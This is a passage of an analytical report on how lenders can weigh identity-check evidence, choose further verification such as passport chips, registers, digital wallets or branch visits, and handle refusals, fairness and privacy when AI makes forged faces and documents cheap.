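[P(*A* | fabricated) / P(*A* | genuine)] × [P(*B* | fabricated, *A*) / P(*B* | genuine, *A*)]

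The right-hand bracket concerns only applicants who have already produced result *A*. Suppose a lender buys a second vendor's face match, which accepts every applicant the existing one accepts. Both probabilities in the bracket are then 1, so the additional pass does not change the odds.

Software that multiplied the two products' separate likelihood ratios would put the chance of fabrication at about 0.011% after an applicant passed both. The true figure would still be 0.11%, ten times higher. This lender would make the loan either way, but a lender that used the lower figure to justify a much larger loan could be badly wrong.

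Treating related checks as independent is a worse mistake when applicants fail. A genuine applicant in a dark room might fail three checks that all depend on the same picture. If the three checks always agree, the chance of fabrication is 15.4%, the same as after one failure. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent gives 98%. A lender that trusted this figure would refuse these applicants without further checks, even though about five in six are genuine.

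According to Elkan, naive Bayesian classifiers, which multiply evidence in this way, tend to give probabilities too close to 0 or 1, although they usually rank cases in the right order. He therefore suggests finding the threshold by experiment instead of treating the probabilities as accurate. A lender could do this with applications that stronger checks have already shown to be genuine or fake.

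The $84 value of the further check also depended on the two checks making errors independently. If more than about 21% of the fakes that the existing check caught could pass the further one, a pass would no longer justify lending. The lender therefore needs the further check's false acceptance rate among fakes that have already failed the existing check, which may differ from its ordinary rate, 10% in this example. A vendor that tests its product in isolation can't supply that figure, so the lender has to run both checks on the same attacks.

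### Why a higher interest rate doesn't help

Lenders normally charge riskier borrowers more, but to break even on the 585 flagged applicants this way, this lender would have to make $909 on each genuine borrower instead of $200, even if they all accepted the offer. If half of the genuine borrowers go elsewhere, the 90 fabricated applicants remain, and the lender has to make $1,818 on each genuine borrower who stays. Raising the price again drives away more of them.

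Raising the interest rate doesn't deter applicants who use fabricated identities and never intend to repay, so only genuine applicants pay the increase.

*Credit Rationing in Markets with Imperfect Information* (Stiglitz and Weiss, 1981) describes a milder version of this problem among honest borrowers. In its model, firms want loans for projects with the same average return but different risks, and the bank can't tell how risky each project is. If a project fails, the borrower loses only the collateral and the bank bears the rest of the loss, so risky projects are better for borrowers and worse for the bank. When the interest rate rises, borrowers with safe projects drop out first. Those who remain may also choose riskier projects.

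The bank's average return therefore rises with the interest rate up to a point and can then fall. At the most profitable rate, more people may want loans than the bank has money for. It then turns some of them away, even though they would pay a higher rate and look identical to borrowers it has accepted. Economists call this credit rationing.

Stiglitz (1995) later qualified this result in *A Unifying Theory of Credit and Equity Rationing in Markets with Adverse Selection*, reporting that rationing disappears from the 1981 model if firms raise money by selling shares in their profits instead of borrowing. This alternative does not help against fabricated applicants, because they have no profits to sell shares in.

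Stiglitz and Weiss modelled risky borrowers, not fraudulent ones, but their argument also fits a fabricated applicant, the extreme case of a borrower who would accept any interest rate. Their account of rationing, in which a bank lends to some applicants and refuses others who look identical, fits less well. Their bank profits from the loans it makes and turns people away because its funds are limited. If a group of identical-looking applicants loses money on average, lending to half of them only halves the loss, so the lender has to refuse the whole group or find evidence that distinguishes between its members.

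### What is lost when a signal becomes cheap to forge

In *Job Market Signaling*, Spence (1973) considered employers who can't observe how productive a job applicant is. A signal, such as education, separates good applicants from weak ones only if the good ones need less money or effort to acquire it. Spence suggested that the same reasoning would apply to loans and consumer credit.

In his example, a weak worker is worth 1 to an employer and a strong worker is worth 2. An amount *y* of education costs a weak worker *y* and a strong one *y*/2. The employer pays 2 to anybody with at least *y*\* of education and 1 to everybody else. Reaching *y*\* raises a worker's pay by 1, which is less than it costs a weak worker if *y*\* is above 1 and more than it costs a strong worker if *y*\* is below 2. Any requirement between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups.

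If education becomes cheaper for weak workers, so that each unit costs them *c* instead of 1, the requirement has to be above 1/*c* to keep them out. When *c* falls to 0.75, only requirements between 1.33 and 2 work. When *c* falls to 0.5, the requirement would have to be above 2, and at that level the strong workers would not meet it either.

In identity checks, genuine applicants correspond to the strong workers and forgers to the weak ones. When fakes become easier to make, a lender can ask for more photographs and gestures, but each request also takes genuine applicants' time. Once forgers can produce the evidence as easily as genuine applicants can, asking for more of it does not help the lender tell them apart.

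Spence calls traits that people can change "signals" and those they can't, such as race, "indices". A face used to be close to an index, at least in person. Over remote video, it has become a signal that is increasingly easy to change.

Hiring provides some evidence of what happens when AI can write applications. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied written applications on Freelancer.com, an online market for freelance work. Before language models were common, tailoring an application one standard deviation more closely to the job raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as asking for $26 less. Afterwards, employers' willingness to pay for tailoring fell sharply, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the workers they hired would finish the job.

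To isolate the effect of losing the signal, Galdin and Silbert simulated the earlier market without it. In the simulation, employers hired the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. One reason is that employers had little else to go on, since workers' visible characteristics explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. By analogy, the genuine applicants who lose most when a selfie stops being informative are probably those with no credit history or other records.

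Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, found that after the same site introduced an AI writing tool, the correlation between tailored cover letters and callbacks fell by 52%, and employers gave more weight to work histories instead.

*The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) analyses such a switch mathematically. Job applicants can submit written work, which AI makes easier to imitate, or harder evidence such as a supervised trial. The harder evidence can still separate strong applicants from weak ones when written work no longer does. But in some cases, requiring more of it leaves employers knowing less, because the company selling AI help changes its product and prices to serve weaker applicants instead of stronger ones. The result suggests that a lender should expect sellers of fakes to respond to any new requirement, though it doesn't predict how, because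 Vaccari's applicants are real people of differing ability.

### If the prior is wrong

The obvious objection to the lending rule is that nobody knows *p*. Public evidence supports initial estimates from 0.1% to 5%, though the highest was justified only briefly, and these estimates lead to different decisions about the same flagged applicant.

| Prior | Fabricated, after a pass | Fabricated, after a fail | Decision after a fail, without more evidence | Value of a further check after a fail |
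|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.01% | 1.8% | Lend | $70 |
| 1% | 0.11% | 15.4% | Refuse | $84 |
| 5% | 0.55% | 48.6% | Refuse | None |

The objection matters less for applicants who pass. The lender should accept them at any prior below about 27%, so it needs only a rough estimate of the prior. For applicants who fail, the decision changes at a prior of about 0.22%, which is well inside the plausible range. A large bank that starts from 0.1% should therefore lend to these applicants, while a fast online lender with a higher prior should refuse them.

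A cautious lender could choose the option with the best worst case. For flagged applicants that means refusing, because at a 5% prior the lender loses money on average even if it lends only to those who pass a further check. The decision then depends only on the most pessimistic estimate in the range, however unlikely the lender thinks that estimate is.

Alternatively, the lender could minimise its largest regret, which is the most it could lose by not knowing the true prior. If a further check costs $10, asking for it and lending to those who pass has a largest regret of about $156 per flagged applicant, compared with $168 for refusing at once and more than $2,300 for lending at once. Asking is therefore only slightly better than refusing, and refusing would be better if the check cost more than about $16.

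*Multiple Reject Thresholds* also shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities are wrong, and recommends a separate threshold for each class. The test used remote-sensing images, so it is weak evidence of how much a lender would benefit. Still, a lender could set the two edges of its "ask" zone separately by testing different values on confirmed cases.

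### Harm that never reaches the lender's accounts

*L* includes only the lender's own losses. It excludes harm to impersonated people who have to dispute debts, and to people who lose money to scams run through fabricated accounts.

Leaving out scam victims' losses can reverse a bank's decision about whether to open an account. Suppose a genuine customer is worth $50 to the bank and a fabricated account costs it $300, roughly the Amsterdam court's compensation per account. If the bank counted only its own losses, it would accept any applicant with less than a 14% chance of being fabricated. If each fabricated account also cost scam victims $5,000, counting that loss would lower the threshold to 0.9%.

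Refusals cause harm outside the accounts as well. A genuine applicant may miss a rent payment or turn to a more expensive lender. Writing *H* for the outside harm from accepting a fabricated applicant and *W* for the outside harm from refusing a genuine one, the threshold becomes

*q* / (1 − *q*) < (*G* + *W*) / (*L* + *H*)

Both are hard to estimate, and leaving them out sets them to zero, which is certainly wrong.

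US customer identification rules, published in the eCFR (the government's online edition of federal regulations), require a bank to have procedures that let it form a "reasonable belief" that it knows each customer's true identity. The bank must also have procedures for cases where it can't form that belief, including when it should not open an account and how a customer may use one while the bank is still trying to verify their identity.

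The quoted standard doesn't specify a probability. A bank that expects 1% of applicants to be fake could say that it is 99% sure of each one even if its check were useless or it checked nobody, but a regulator would be unlikely to accept that as verification. A bank can therefore use the lending rule to decide when to be stricter than the law, but a high expected profit doesn't excuse it from establishing who the customer is.

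### Genuine people whom the checks refuse more often

An average false refusal rate can hide large differences between groups, as it did for one of the systems in the study by Fatima and colleagues. Suppose the check fails 10% of genuine applicants in one group and 5% of all other genuine applicants, but catches fakes equally well in both. A fail has a likelihood ratio of 9 in that group instead of 18, so a flagged applicant has an 8.3% chance of being fabricated instead of 15.4%. Both figures are above the 3.8% threshold for refusal, so without further evidence the lender refuses everyone it flags. Genuine applicants in that group are therefore twice as likely to be refused as other genuine applicants.

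A second check for people who fail the first can prevent most of these wrongful refusals if the two checks' errors are independent. If each check fails 10% of the group's genuine applicants and 5% of other genuine applicants, only 1% of the group and 0.25% of the others will fail both. The group's refusal rate is then four times that of other people, up from twice, but far fewer people in either group lose a loan. If both checks fail on the same faces, the group's refusal rate stays at 10%. A lender should therefore offer people who fail a face check a way to prove their identity that doesn't involve their face.

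The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which writes the regulation for the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, used to apply an "effects test", under which a neutral policy could be unlawful if it hurt one group more than another. A final rule of April 2026 removed the test and declared that the act does not recognise such claims, according to the bureau's page for *12 CFR Part 1002*. The rule took effect on 21 July, and most of the roughly 64,500 comments on the proposal opposed it, according to *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a summary by the law firm Husch Blackwell. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, argues in *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B* that the rule "guts" the bureau's fair-lending enforcement.

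The act still prohibits discrimination by race, sex, age and several other characteristics, so a lender can't safely correct the imbalance by setting a different threshold for each race. It can measure refusals by group and replace a check that performs badly.

### What lenders owe a refused applicant

A US lender must notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete credit application. If it refuses, it must give the specific main reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to describe the factors the lender actually used. Under the regulation, as quoted in America's Credit Unions' *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?*, citing only internal policies or a failed score isn't enough.

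The CFPB's *Appendix C to Part 1002* contains a sample refusal form that lists being unable to verify income, employment or residence, but not identity. So a lender that refuses somebody over a failed document check has to write in the real reason instead of ticking the nearest box.

This duty seems to conflict with NIST's advice not to tell unsuccessful applicants exactly why they failed. But under the commentary, a lender has to name the factor without having to explain how or why it counted against the applicant. Telling an applicant "We could not verify your identity document" would probably satisfy the credit rules without revealing which security feature looked wrong.

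A lender that wants more evidence can send a notice of incompleteness, which lists the missing information and sets a deadline. If the applicant doesn't reply in time, the lender has met its notice duties but must keep its records, according to Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act*. If the lender already has enough information to decide and refuses because of a failed liveness check, it must give that as the reason rather than incompleteness. If an employee reviews an application because of its borderline score and then refuses it, the reasons given must come from both the score and the employee's review.

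Lenders must give specific reasons for refusing an applicant, even if they use complex software to decide. The bureau confirmed in CFPB (2022), a statement on "black-box" credit models, that this duty applies however complicated the algorithm is. On 12 May 2025, it withdrew the circular containing this advice and a later one about the sample forms, according to CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*. But the regulation still requires specific reasons, and the commentary on the factors actually scored remains in place.

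A new EU consumer credit directive has applied since 20 November 2026, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2023/2225* (2023). If a lender uses automated processing to assess whether a consumer can repay, the consumer can demand human intervention. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment, with its logic and risks (Article 18, reproduced by Lawplayer). The consumer can also give their view and request a review of both the assessment and the decision (Mondaq, *Consumer Credit Directive II*).

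These rights concern the assessment of creditworthiness, so they may not cover an applicant whom an identity check turns away before that assessment begins. The directive leaves in place Article 22 of the EU's data protection law (Library of Congress, 2023), which restricts fully automated decisions with serious effects on a person. A refused applicant might therefore have a right to human review under one law but not the other. But a reviewer who looks only at the same selfie and score is likely to repeat the software's mistake.

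Article 18 also limits a lender's ability to accept a doubtful applicant and reconsider later. The lender can't cancel a signed agreement on the grounds that it assessed the borrower's creditworthiness badly, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information. That exception would normally cover a fabricated borrower, but the money has usually gone by the time the lender can prove the fabrication.

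## Choosing further evidence: chips, registers, digital wallets and human review

Further evidence is most useful when it is hard to fabricate and fails for different reasons from the first checks, which rules out checking the same selfie again. The lender must also consider how long the evidence takes to obtain and how many genuine applicants can't supply it.

### Why somebody has to vouch for the applicant

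A lender is unlikely to avoid the need for outside evidence by making its own tests harder, and a proof from computer science explains why. In a Sybil attack, one party poses as many. *The Sybil Attack* (Douceur, 2002) considers a computer whose only information about other parties comes from the messages they send, and which must establish that two identities belong to two different parties.

If the computer runs its own tests, two parties can prove that they are distinct only by doing something that one party couldn't do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at once. The test can't demand more than the weakest honest party can manage, so an attacker with ρ times that party's resources can pass as ρ different parties. If the tests happen at different times, the attacker can pass as any number of parties by reusing the same resources for each test.

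References don't solve the problem. If a newcomer needs *q* accepted identities to vouch for it, an attacker who controls *q* of them can add as many more as they like.

Douceur concludes that without a trusted authority, preventing these attacks would require everyone to have nearly equal resources and to take the tests simultaneously. Accepting an identity because others vouch for it would also require more parties to vouch than there are dishonest parties. He considers these conditions unrealistic in a large system.

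Lenders test applicants one at a time, so a person with the right equipment can go through the selfie check repeatedly, as the man in Amsterdam did. The proof concerns computing resources, not faces. If a lender could be sure it was seeing real faces, it could compare each one with those of earlier applicants. But once software can generate faces on demand, an attacker with enough computing power can produce the face on video too.

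A trusted authority is necessary but not sufficient. *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack* points out that the authority must still give each party exactly one identity, and that Douceur offers no method for doing so. A lender that relies on a passport office therefore also relies on how well that office checks people.

### How a passport chip proves where its data came from

A modern passport contains a chip with the holder's details and portrait. The issuing government signs this data digitally with a secret "private key". Anybody with the matching public key can check the signature, but only someone with the private key can create it.

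The check also uses hashes. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a file, and any change to the file produces a different code. ICAO's *Machine Readable Travel Documents* (2015), from the UN's aviation agency, sets out the process for border control. In a lender's app it would go as follows:

1. The app reads the printed lines at the bottom of the passport's photo page, which normally supply the key for opening the chip. The applicant then holds the passport against the phone.
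2. The app copies the chip's files, along with a signed list that contains a hash of each file.
3. The lender checks the certificate of the office that signed the list. That certificate must lead back to the issuing country's master certificate, which the lender needs to have obtained from a source it trusts.
4. The lender uses the office's public key to check the signature on the list.
5. The lender recalculates each file's hash and compares it with the one on the list.

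Verification fails if even one character on the chip has changed, according to ICAO's *Basics of ePassport Cryptography*. A photograph of a passport can't pass this check because it captures only the printed page, which doesn't include the signature. Replacing the portrait changes its hash, so a forger would need to sign a new list of hashes with the government's private key, which better image generators can't supply.

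The chip also gives the lender a trustworthy portrait to compare with the selfie. In the April 2025 Hong Kong case, the group chose the pictures on the cards, which it could not have done with signed portraits.

These steps, which ICAO calls passive authentication, don't detect an exact copy of a chip's contents. To detect copies, some passport chips also hold a private key that they never release. The lender sends a random number, the chip signs it, and a copy fails because it doesn't have the key. ICAO makes this check optional for issuing countries, so a lender can't require it for every passport. The lender should generate the number and check the reply on its own servers, because it doesn't control the applicant's phone.

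Passive authentication also fails, or is at best inconclusive, for a genuine passport if the lender has no trusted certificate for the issuing country, as Privacy by Design's *Passive Authentication (PA)* explains.

Passport chips sometimes fail. When a chip doesn't respond to the reader, ICAO's *epassport validation roadmap tool system requirements* suggests that a border officer look for signs of tampering and, if necessary, send the traveller for a second inspection. A lender also needs an alternative that is about as hard to fake as the chip. If it accepts a photograph instead, it gains very little from checking chips, since any attacker can say that the chip is broken.

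Suppose 70% of genuine applicants can complete a chip check, but only 1% of fabricated applicants can, because few attackers have the physical passport. In the earlier lending example, an applicant who failed the first check had a 15.4% chance of being fabricated. If that applicant then passes the chip check, the chance falls to about 0.3%. If the applicant can't complete it, the chance rises to about 38%, but most such applicants are still genuine. The lender should treat a pass as strong evidence that the applicant is genuine, and an incomplete check as a reason to try another kind of evidence.

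This calculation assumes that the chip check and the first check fail independently. That assumption holds for forgers, but a thief with a real passport and a good face swap can pass both checks.

### Asking the issuer

The lender can also ask the issuer whether its records match the application. US lenders can do this through the Social Security Administration's *electronic Consent Based Social Security Number Verification (eCBSV) Service*. The lender gets the applicant's written consent, which can be electronic, and submits their name, date of birth and Social Security number. The service returns "yes" or "no", identifies any detail that doesn't match, and indicates whether the agency has a record of the person's death.

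The service should catch a synthetic identity that combines a real child's number with an invented name, but not an impersonator who has copied all three details from the same victim.

The service costs $5,100 a year for up to 10,000 checks, or 51 cents each for a lender that uses them all. At 10,001 checks, the annual fee rises to $37,125, or about $3.71 each.

A small lender may gain little from checking everybody if it refuses everyone who fails. In the lending example, 10 fabricated applicants and 9,405 genuine ones passed the first check. Suppose two of the ten are invented people whose details don't match, and 0.2% of genuine applicants also fail to match because of a typing error or a change of name. Refusing the two invented people avoids $10,000 in losses, but refusing the 19 genuine ones costs the lender $3,800 in profit. After the fee, it gains $1,100. It does much better if it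 lets people correct their details, provided that fraudsters can't use this to guess the right ones.

Fewer lenders have joined than the financial industry estimated, and a 2023 Federal Register notice describes participation as "markedly lower". GAO, the US Congress's audit office, found no significant increase in users between the opening of general enrolment in fiscal year 2022 and December 2023. By the end of fiscal year 2023, the service had cost about $58 million and recovered about $25 million. The law requires users to cover the full cost, and Federal News Network quotes a warning that losing users would force another fee increase.

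Issuers' records can also show that a document is no longer valid. Checking a list of lost cards could have stopped every application in the April 2025 Hong Kong case, if the banks had access to such a list and the owners' reports had reached it in time.

### Digital wallets and mobile driving licences

A digital identity wallet is a phone app that holds documents signed by their issuers, such as a mobile driving licence. It works much like a passport chip. The phone holds a private key as well as the signed data, so the verifier can send a fresh challenge that someone with only a copied file can't answer.

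Unlike a passport chip, a wallet can disclose selected details without revealing the whole document. The issuer combines each detail with a random value, hashes each combination separately and signs the list of hashes. To prove an address, the phone sends the address, its random value and the signed list. The verifier recalculates that one hash and learns nothing about the other details. If the hashes did not include random values, the verifier could discover a hidden date of birth by trying every possible date until a hash matched.

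European lenders can't rely on digital wallets yet. An EU regulation that took effect in May 2024 requires each member state to offer one by 2026, according to the European Commission's *New round of EU Digital Identity Wallet implementing regulations adopted*, and the exact deadline is 24 December. By mid-September only three of the 27 countries had delivered one, according to Euronews' *EU digital wallet* (2026). On 2 December, Daily Baltic's *EU digital identity wallet likely to launch in first half of 2027* (2026) reported that a Latvian official expected practically no country to meet the deadline.

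These accounts may differ because a country can release an app before anyone can certify it. Biometric Update's *EU Commission doubtful all member states will be able launch EUDI wallets* reports that, early in the year, the EU's cybersecurity agency did not expect a technical standard for the wallets' security to be ready by December. The Commission is still developing the certification requirements, according to the Daily Baltic report.

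Banks and other regulated businesses have about a year after the deadline to start accepting wallets, according to *EU Digital Identity Wallet*, by the consultancy GDPRLocal. *Digital wallet, or the European Union Digital Identity application (EUDI Wallet)*, by Estonia's information system authority (RIA), says wallets are voluntary and generally free, and that people can keep using other electronic identification. Lenders will therefore still need another way to verify applicants after the rollout.

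The security of a wallet also depends on how people enrol. If an issuer gives out wallets after a remote selfie check, a face swap that fools a bank might also fool the issuer. The bank would then receive a valid signature on a false identity. Before treating a wallet as independent evidence, a lender should find out how the issuer identified the holder.

### The privacy objection

Critics of digital identity worry that one credential used everywhere could let governments or companies track people from service to service. Euronews' *One wallet, 27 systems* (2026) asks whether the EU can build an untraceable credential.

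Selective disclosure protects a customer's privacy less with a lender than with a shop that only needs to know whether the customer is over 18, because the lender has a legal duty to learn who the customer is. The wallet can still keep unrelated information from the lender, such as a disability certificate or education record.

Hiding details doesn't by itself prevent tracking. If a phone presents the same signature every time, two companies can compare records and recognise the same person. Wallets can avoid this by using a fresh credential for each presentation, or a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the credential behind it. According to GDPRLocal, the EU's rules call for unlinkability as well as selective disclosure.

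Personhood credentials put much more weight on privacy. *Personhood credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) defines them as digital credentials that let people prove they are human without revealing anything else. An issuer may give each person at most one. The holder appears under a different pseudonym at each service, and nobody can link the pseudonyms, even if the services and the issuer work together.

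The proposal relies on the paper's claims that AI can't pass as a person offline and can't break advanced cryptography. Enrolment therefore needs an offline step, such as appearing in person. The claim about cryptography needs regular review, because a credential is no longer secure if the cryptography behind it can be broken.

A personhood credential shows a lender that an applicant is a person but not which person, so it can't meet the KYC duty. It could still limit repeat applications. If a bank accepted credentials from a single issuer and allowed one account per credential, somebody who wanted 47 accounts would need 47 people's credentials. If the bank accepted five issuers, each person could open five accounts.

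The privacy protection also prevents lenders from noticing an attacker who applies to several of them. The 2023 Hong Kong group applied to 20 firms, and under this design each firm would have seen an unrelated pseudonym. The separate pseudonyms also protect honest users from being tracked, so they are not a flaw in the design.

Adler and colleagues acknowledge that a few issuers could gain a lot of power, and that people without credentials could lose access to services. About 850 million people have no official identity document, and an estimated 3.3 billion have no official digital identity for online transactions. Adler and colleagues also note that India's Supreme Court ruled that banks may not require details from Aadhaar, the national identity system, to open an account.

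### What human reviewers notice

Sending a doubtful file to an employee seems like a natural safeguard. But controlled studies suggest that people are poor at recognising AI-made faces.

Gray, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Training human super-recognizers’ detection and discrimination of AI-generated faces*, showed people real and AI-generated faces one at a time. Untrained people with ordinary abilities identified about 30% of the AI faces. "Super-recognisers", who are exceptionally good with faces, identified 41%. In separate groups that received about five minutes of training, people with ordinary abilities identified 51% and super-recognisers identified 64%.

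Despite the 51%, the trained ordinary group's judgements were no better than chance, because it flagged real faces about as often as fake ones. The trained super-recognisers did better, but their average scores imply that they also flagged roughly a third of the real faces. A flag from one of them would therefore have a likelihood ratio of about 1.8, compared with 18 for a failed automated check in the lending example.

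The test used still pictures of invented people, so it doesn't show how well staff would spot a live face swap. It also used an older type of image generator, and images from newer ones may be harder to recognise as fake. *AI-generated images of familiar faces are indistinguishable from real photographs*, which tested pictures of celebrities, suggests that knowing the face may not help much.

The best recent evidence on documents comes from *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026). The researchers hired three people with loan review experience and gave each a set of bank statements, payslips and tax forms. AI agents had changed the name and other identity details in every file. The reviewers knew the work was for research but not that the files were forged.

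Reviewers raised a concern related to an actual edit in only 14 of 132 judgements (10.6%). All 14 concerns involved mismatched numbers, such as two different account numbers in one statement. When reviewers complained about a document's appearance, the features they criticised were also in the genuine original.

| Inconsistency in the file | Judgements | Reviewer found evidence of the edit |
|---|---|---|
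| Within the file | 23 | 9 |
| Only between that file and others | 78 | 5 |
| None found | 31 | 0 |

The study is small, included no genuine files and comes from a company that sells forgery detection, so it can't establish how often loan officers in general miss forgeries. But it suggests that lenders should have software compare the numbers in each file, since 101 of the 132 files contained a discrepancy and the reviewers reported few of them. A more careful forger would leave no discrepancies, and the lender would then have to check with the bank or employer named as the document's issuer.

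More reassuringly, Vinogradov (2026) found in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?* that publicly available image generators could imitate the look of an identity document but not its structural and forensic details. The two findings are compatible because Vinogradov tested AI-generated images of documents, while the loan files were edited versions of real ones. A forensic examiner also looks for details that an employee viewing a picture on a screen is unlikely to notice.

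The mistake that exposed the Amsterdam fraud, a man's selfie submitted with a woman's document, fits the same pattern. Anybody could see the contradiction without judging whether an image was fake. The case is good evidence that a review can catch careless attackers, but the bank had already opened accounts for the same man.

Reviewers may also repeat the software's errors. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* reports experiments in which people compared faces after seeing a computer's verdict. They were generally less accurate after seeing a wrong verdict than when they saw none. A lender should therefore have its reviewers record their own judgement before they see the software's result.

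Experience is a poor guide to which reviewers will match faces accurately. *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014) reports that some passport officers were very accurate, but their accuracy was not related to length of service or training. A lender would do better to test its reviewers and choose the ones who score well.

### Visiting a branch

A branch visit rules out injected video and lets the employee handle the document, but it doesn't guarantee a correct face match. White and colleagues tested passport officers, who compared photographs with people standing in front of them and accepted 14% of the "fraudulent" photos. *A grey area* describes an older experiment in which cashiers accepted about 35% of cards that showed somebody else, even when the person looked nothing like the photograph.

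A realistic mask can fool people in person too. In *Hyper-realistic Face Masks in a Live Passport-Checking Task*, museum visitors acted as passport officers. 82% accepted the match when the passport showed the mask, compared with 8% when it showed a different person's face. An attacker would therefore need a document with a matching photograph, and a signed portrait on a chip makes such a document much harder to forge.

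Despite these error rates, a branch visit can deter attackers better than a more accurate remote check. Each attempt takes time and puts the attacker in front of witnesses and cameras. A man who opens 47 accounts from home would find it much harder to visit a branch 47 times under different names.

In-person visits also burden genuine applicants. A visit may take days to arrange, and it excludes some people who are disabled, live far away or can't leave work. An online lender may have no branches, although it could pay another business to inspect documents.

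### Genuine credentials in the wrong hands

Cryptography can prove that a credential is genuine but not that its owner is using it freely. A thief may have both the phone and its passcode. Some owners rent or sell their credentials, and others apply under pressure from a partner or a criminal. Adler and colleagues list theft and illicit purchase among the threats to personhood credentials, and digital wallets have the same weakness.

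A fresh selfie can help against a thief, but not when the identity's real owner is cooperating with the fraud or under pressure. In those cases the applicant correctly passes every identity check, so the lender has to look for other signs, such as a loan that makes no sense for that customer.

Passport issuers also make mistakes. *Effects of time pressure and time passage on face-matching accuracy* describes genuine passports obtained by impostors through fraud as a key enabler of organised crime at the UK border, and says the scale of the problem is unknown. Such a passport has a valid signature and may carry the impostor's own face. The chip, the selfie and the branch visit would then all confirm the wrong identity, so the lender would need evidence that doesn't depend on the passport, such as a long employment record.

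### Sharing fraud data between lenders

Lenders can also warn each other about identities that criminals have already used. How much this helps depends on how often attackers reuse each one. Suppose every application with a stolen identity has a 68% chance of success, and lenders block an identity as soon as any of them detects it. If a group uses each identity 11 times, sharing cuts its expected successes per identity from about 7.5 to 2.1. If it uses each identity only twice, sharing cuts expected successes from 1.36 to 1.14.

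The Hong Kong group of 2023 submitted up to about 11 loan applications with each stolen card, so information sharing could have helped a great deal. But the group arrested in April 2025 used each card only about twice.

But sharing also spreads mistakes. If a lender reported everyone who failed its first check as a suspected fraudster, a genuine applicant who took one bad selfie could be refused loans across the market. So could a victim of impersonation, because the fraud would be listed under their name. Lenders should therefore share only confirmed cases, record who confirmed them, mark victims as victims and remove errors quickly.

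The law limits sharing too. In the US, section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act protects registered financial firms from liability when they exchange information about suspected money laundering or terrorist financing, but it doesn't cover exchanging customer files for other purposes. A shared list that lenders use to decide who gets credit may also fall under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, which gives consumers the right to see and dispute their records. EU data protection law accepts fraud prevention as a legitimate reason to process personal data, but firms may use only what they need, and face data that identifies a person gets extra protection.

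Replacing identity numbers with plain hashes can still expose the people on a lender's list. There are at most a billion nine-digit Social Security numbers, so a computer can hash them all and look up the matches. To compare lists privately, lenders need a secret key or a more careful cryptographic method.

### Matching the evidence to the doubt

The best further check depends on why the lender is unsure. If the lender doubts that the applicant exists, it should ask the document's issuer. If the document looks altered, reading its chip is better. If the document looks genuine but the video is suspicious, a branch visit lets staff check the applicant in person.

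| Evidence | What it can prove | Who may be left out | Cost and delay | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passport chip | A government signed the data and portrait | People without a passport or suitable phone | Usually quick; no visit | Stolen passport, or deceived issuer |
| Social Security check | Name, birth date and number belong together | People without a number or with outdated records | From 51 cents in the smallest tier; automatic | Impersonation with correct details |
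| Wallet or mobile licence | An issuer signed the details and the right phone holds the key | People without a recent phone or a wallet | Quick once available | Weak enrolment, theft or rental |
| Personhood credential | The holder is a person with one credential from that issuer | People whom no issuer has enrolled | Quick after enrolment, but not widely available | Theft, sale, or several issuers |
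| Remote human review | The file has no contradiction that the reviewer noticed | Few people | Staff time; minutes to days | Convincing fakes, or misleading software |
| Branch visit | A person attended with a physical document | People who can't travel or take time off | Expensive; often days | Lookalikes, masks or a cooperating owner |
| Shared fraud data | Another lender has or hasn't reported the identity | People listed by mistake | Quick once lenders have a system | New identities and false reports |

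A lender should offer more than one way to verify identity, but some applicants may be unable to use any of them. If 30% of genuine applicants can't complete a chip check, 20% can't reach a branch, and the two problems are unrelated, 6% will have neither option. The real overlap is probably larger, because someone with little money may have no passport, an old phone and no easy way to travel. It could be as high as 20%, so the lender needs to count how many of its own applicants can't use any of the methods it offers.

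## Limiting losses after a doubtful applicant is accepted

A lender that has run out of checks can still accept a doubtful applicant with a $100 limit, or delay large withdrawals for a few days, and relax both restrictions as the customer builds up a record. The US identification rules described earlier provide for something similar, requiring a bank's procedures to cover how a customer may use an account while the bank is trying to verify them. The lender must still verify every customer, but a small limit reduces its loss if it makes a mistake.

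### Why honest newcomers pay for cheap identities

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, studied online communities where people can abandon a name with a bad reputation and return under a new one. In their model, players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 and the cooperator loses 1. If both cheat, they get nothing. Players can see the history attached to a name, but they can't tell a real newcomer from a cheat who has changed names.

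Players can treat newcomers well if names are permanent, because a cheat can't escape a bad record. If new names are free, a player can cheat, change names and be welcomed again. Cooperation survives if established players cheat newcomers part of the time and newcomers accept it, which Friedman and Resnick call "paying your dues". Players with a good reputation then protect it, because taking a new name would mean being treated as a newcomer again.

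Everybody could instead agree to stop cooperating forever after a single act of cheating. That also deters cheats, but one mistake would end all cooperation. A lender would be doing roughly the same thing if it stopped accepting new customers after its first fraud.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement gives a much higher average payoff than dues. If a share α of players leaves each period and newcomers replace them, the average payoff under dues is 1 − α/(2 − α), compared with 1 under permanent names. With 10% leaving each period, the payoff is about 5% lower. Everyone who bears the dues is innocent, except players who made accidental mistakes.

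The reasoning applies to lending as long as a criminal would lose less by getting a new identity than by keeping the old one with its bad record, but the 5% figure doesn't carry over because a bank and its borrowers aren't equals who take turns.

### Starting small, and the borrower who waits

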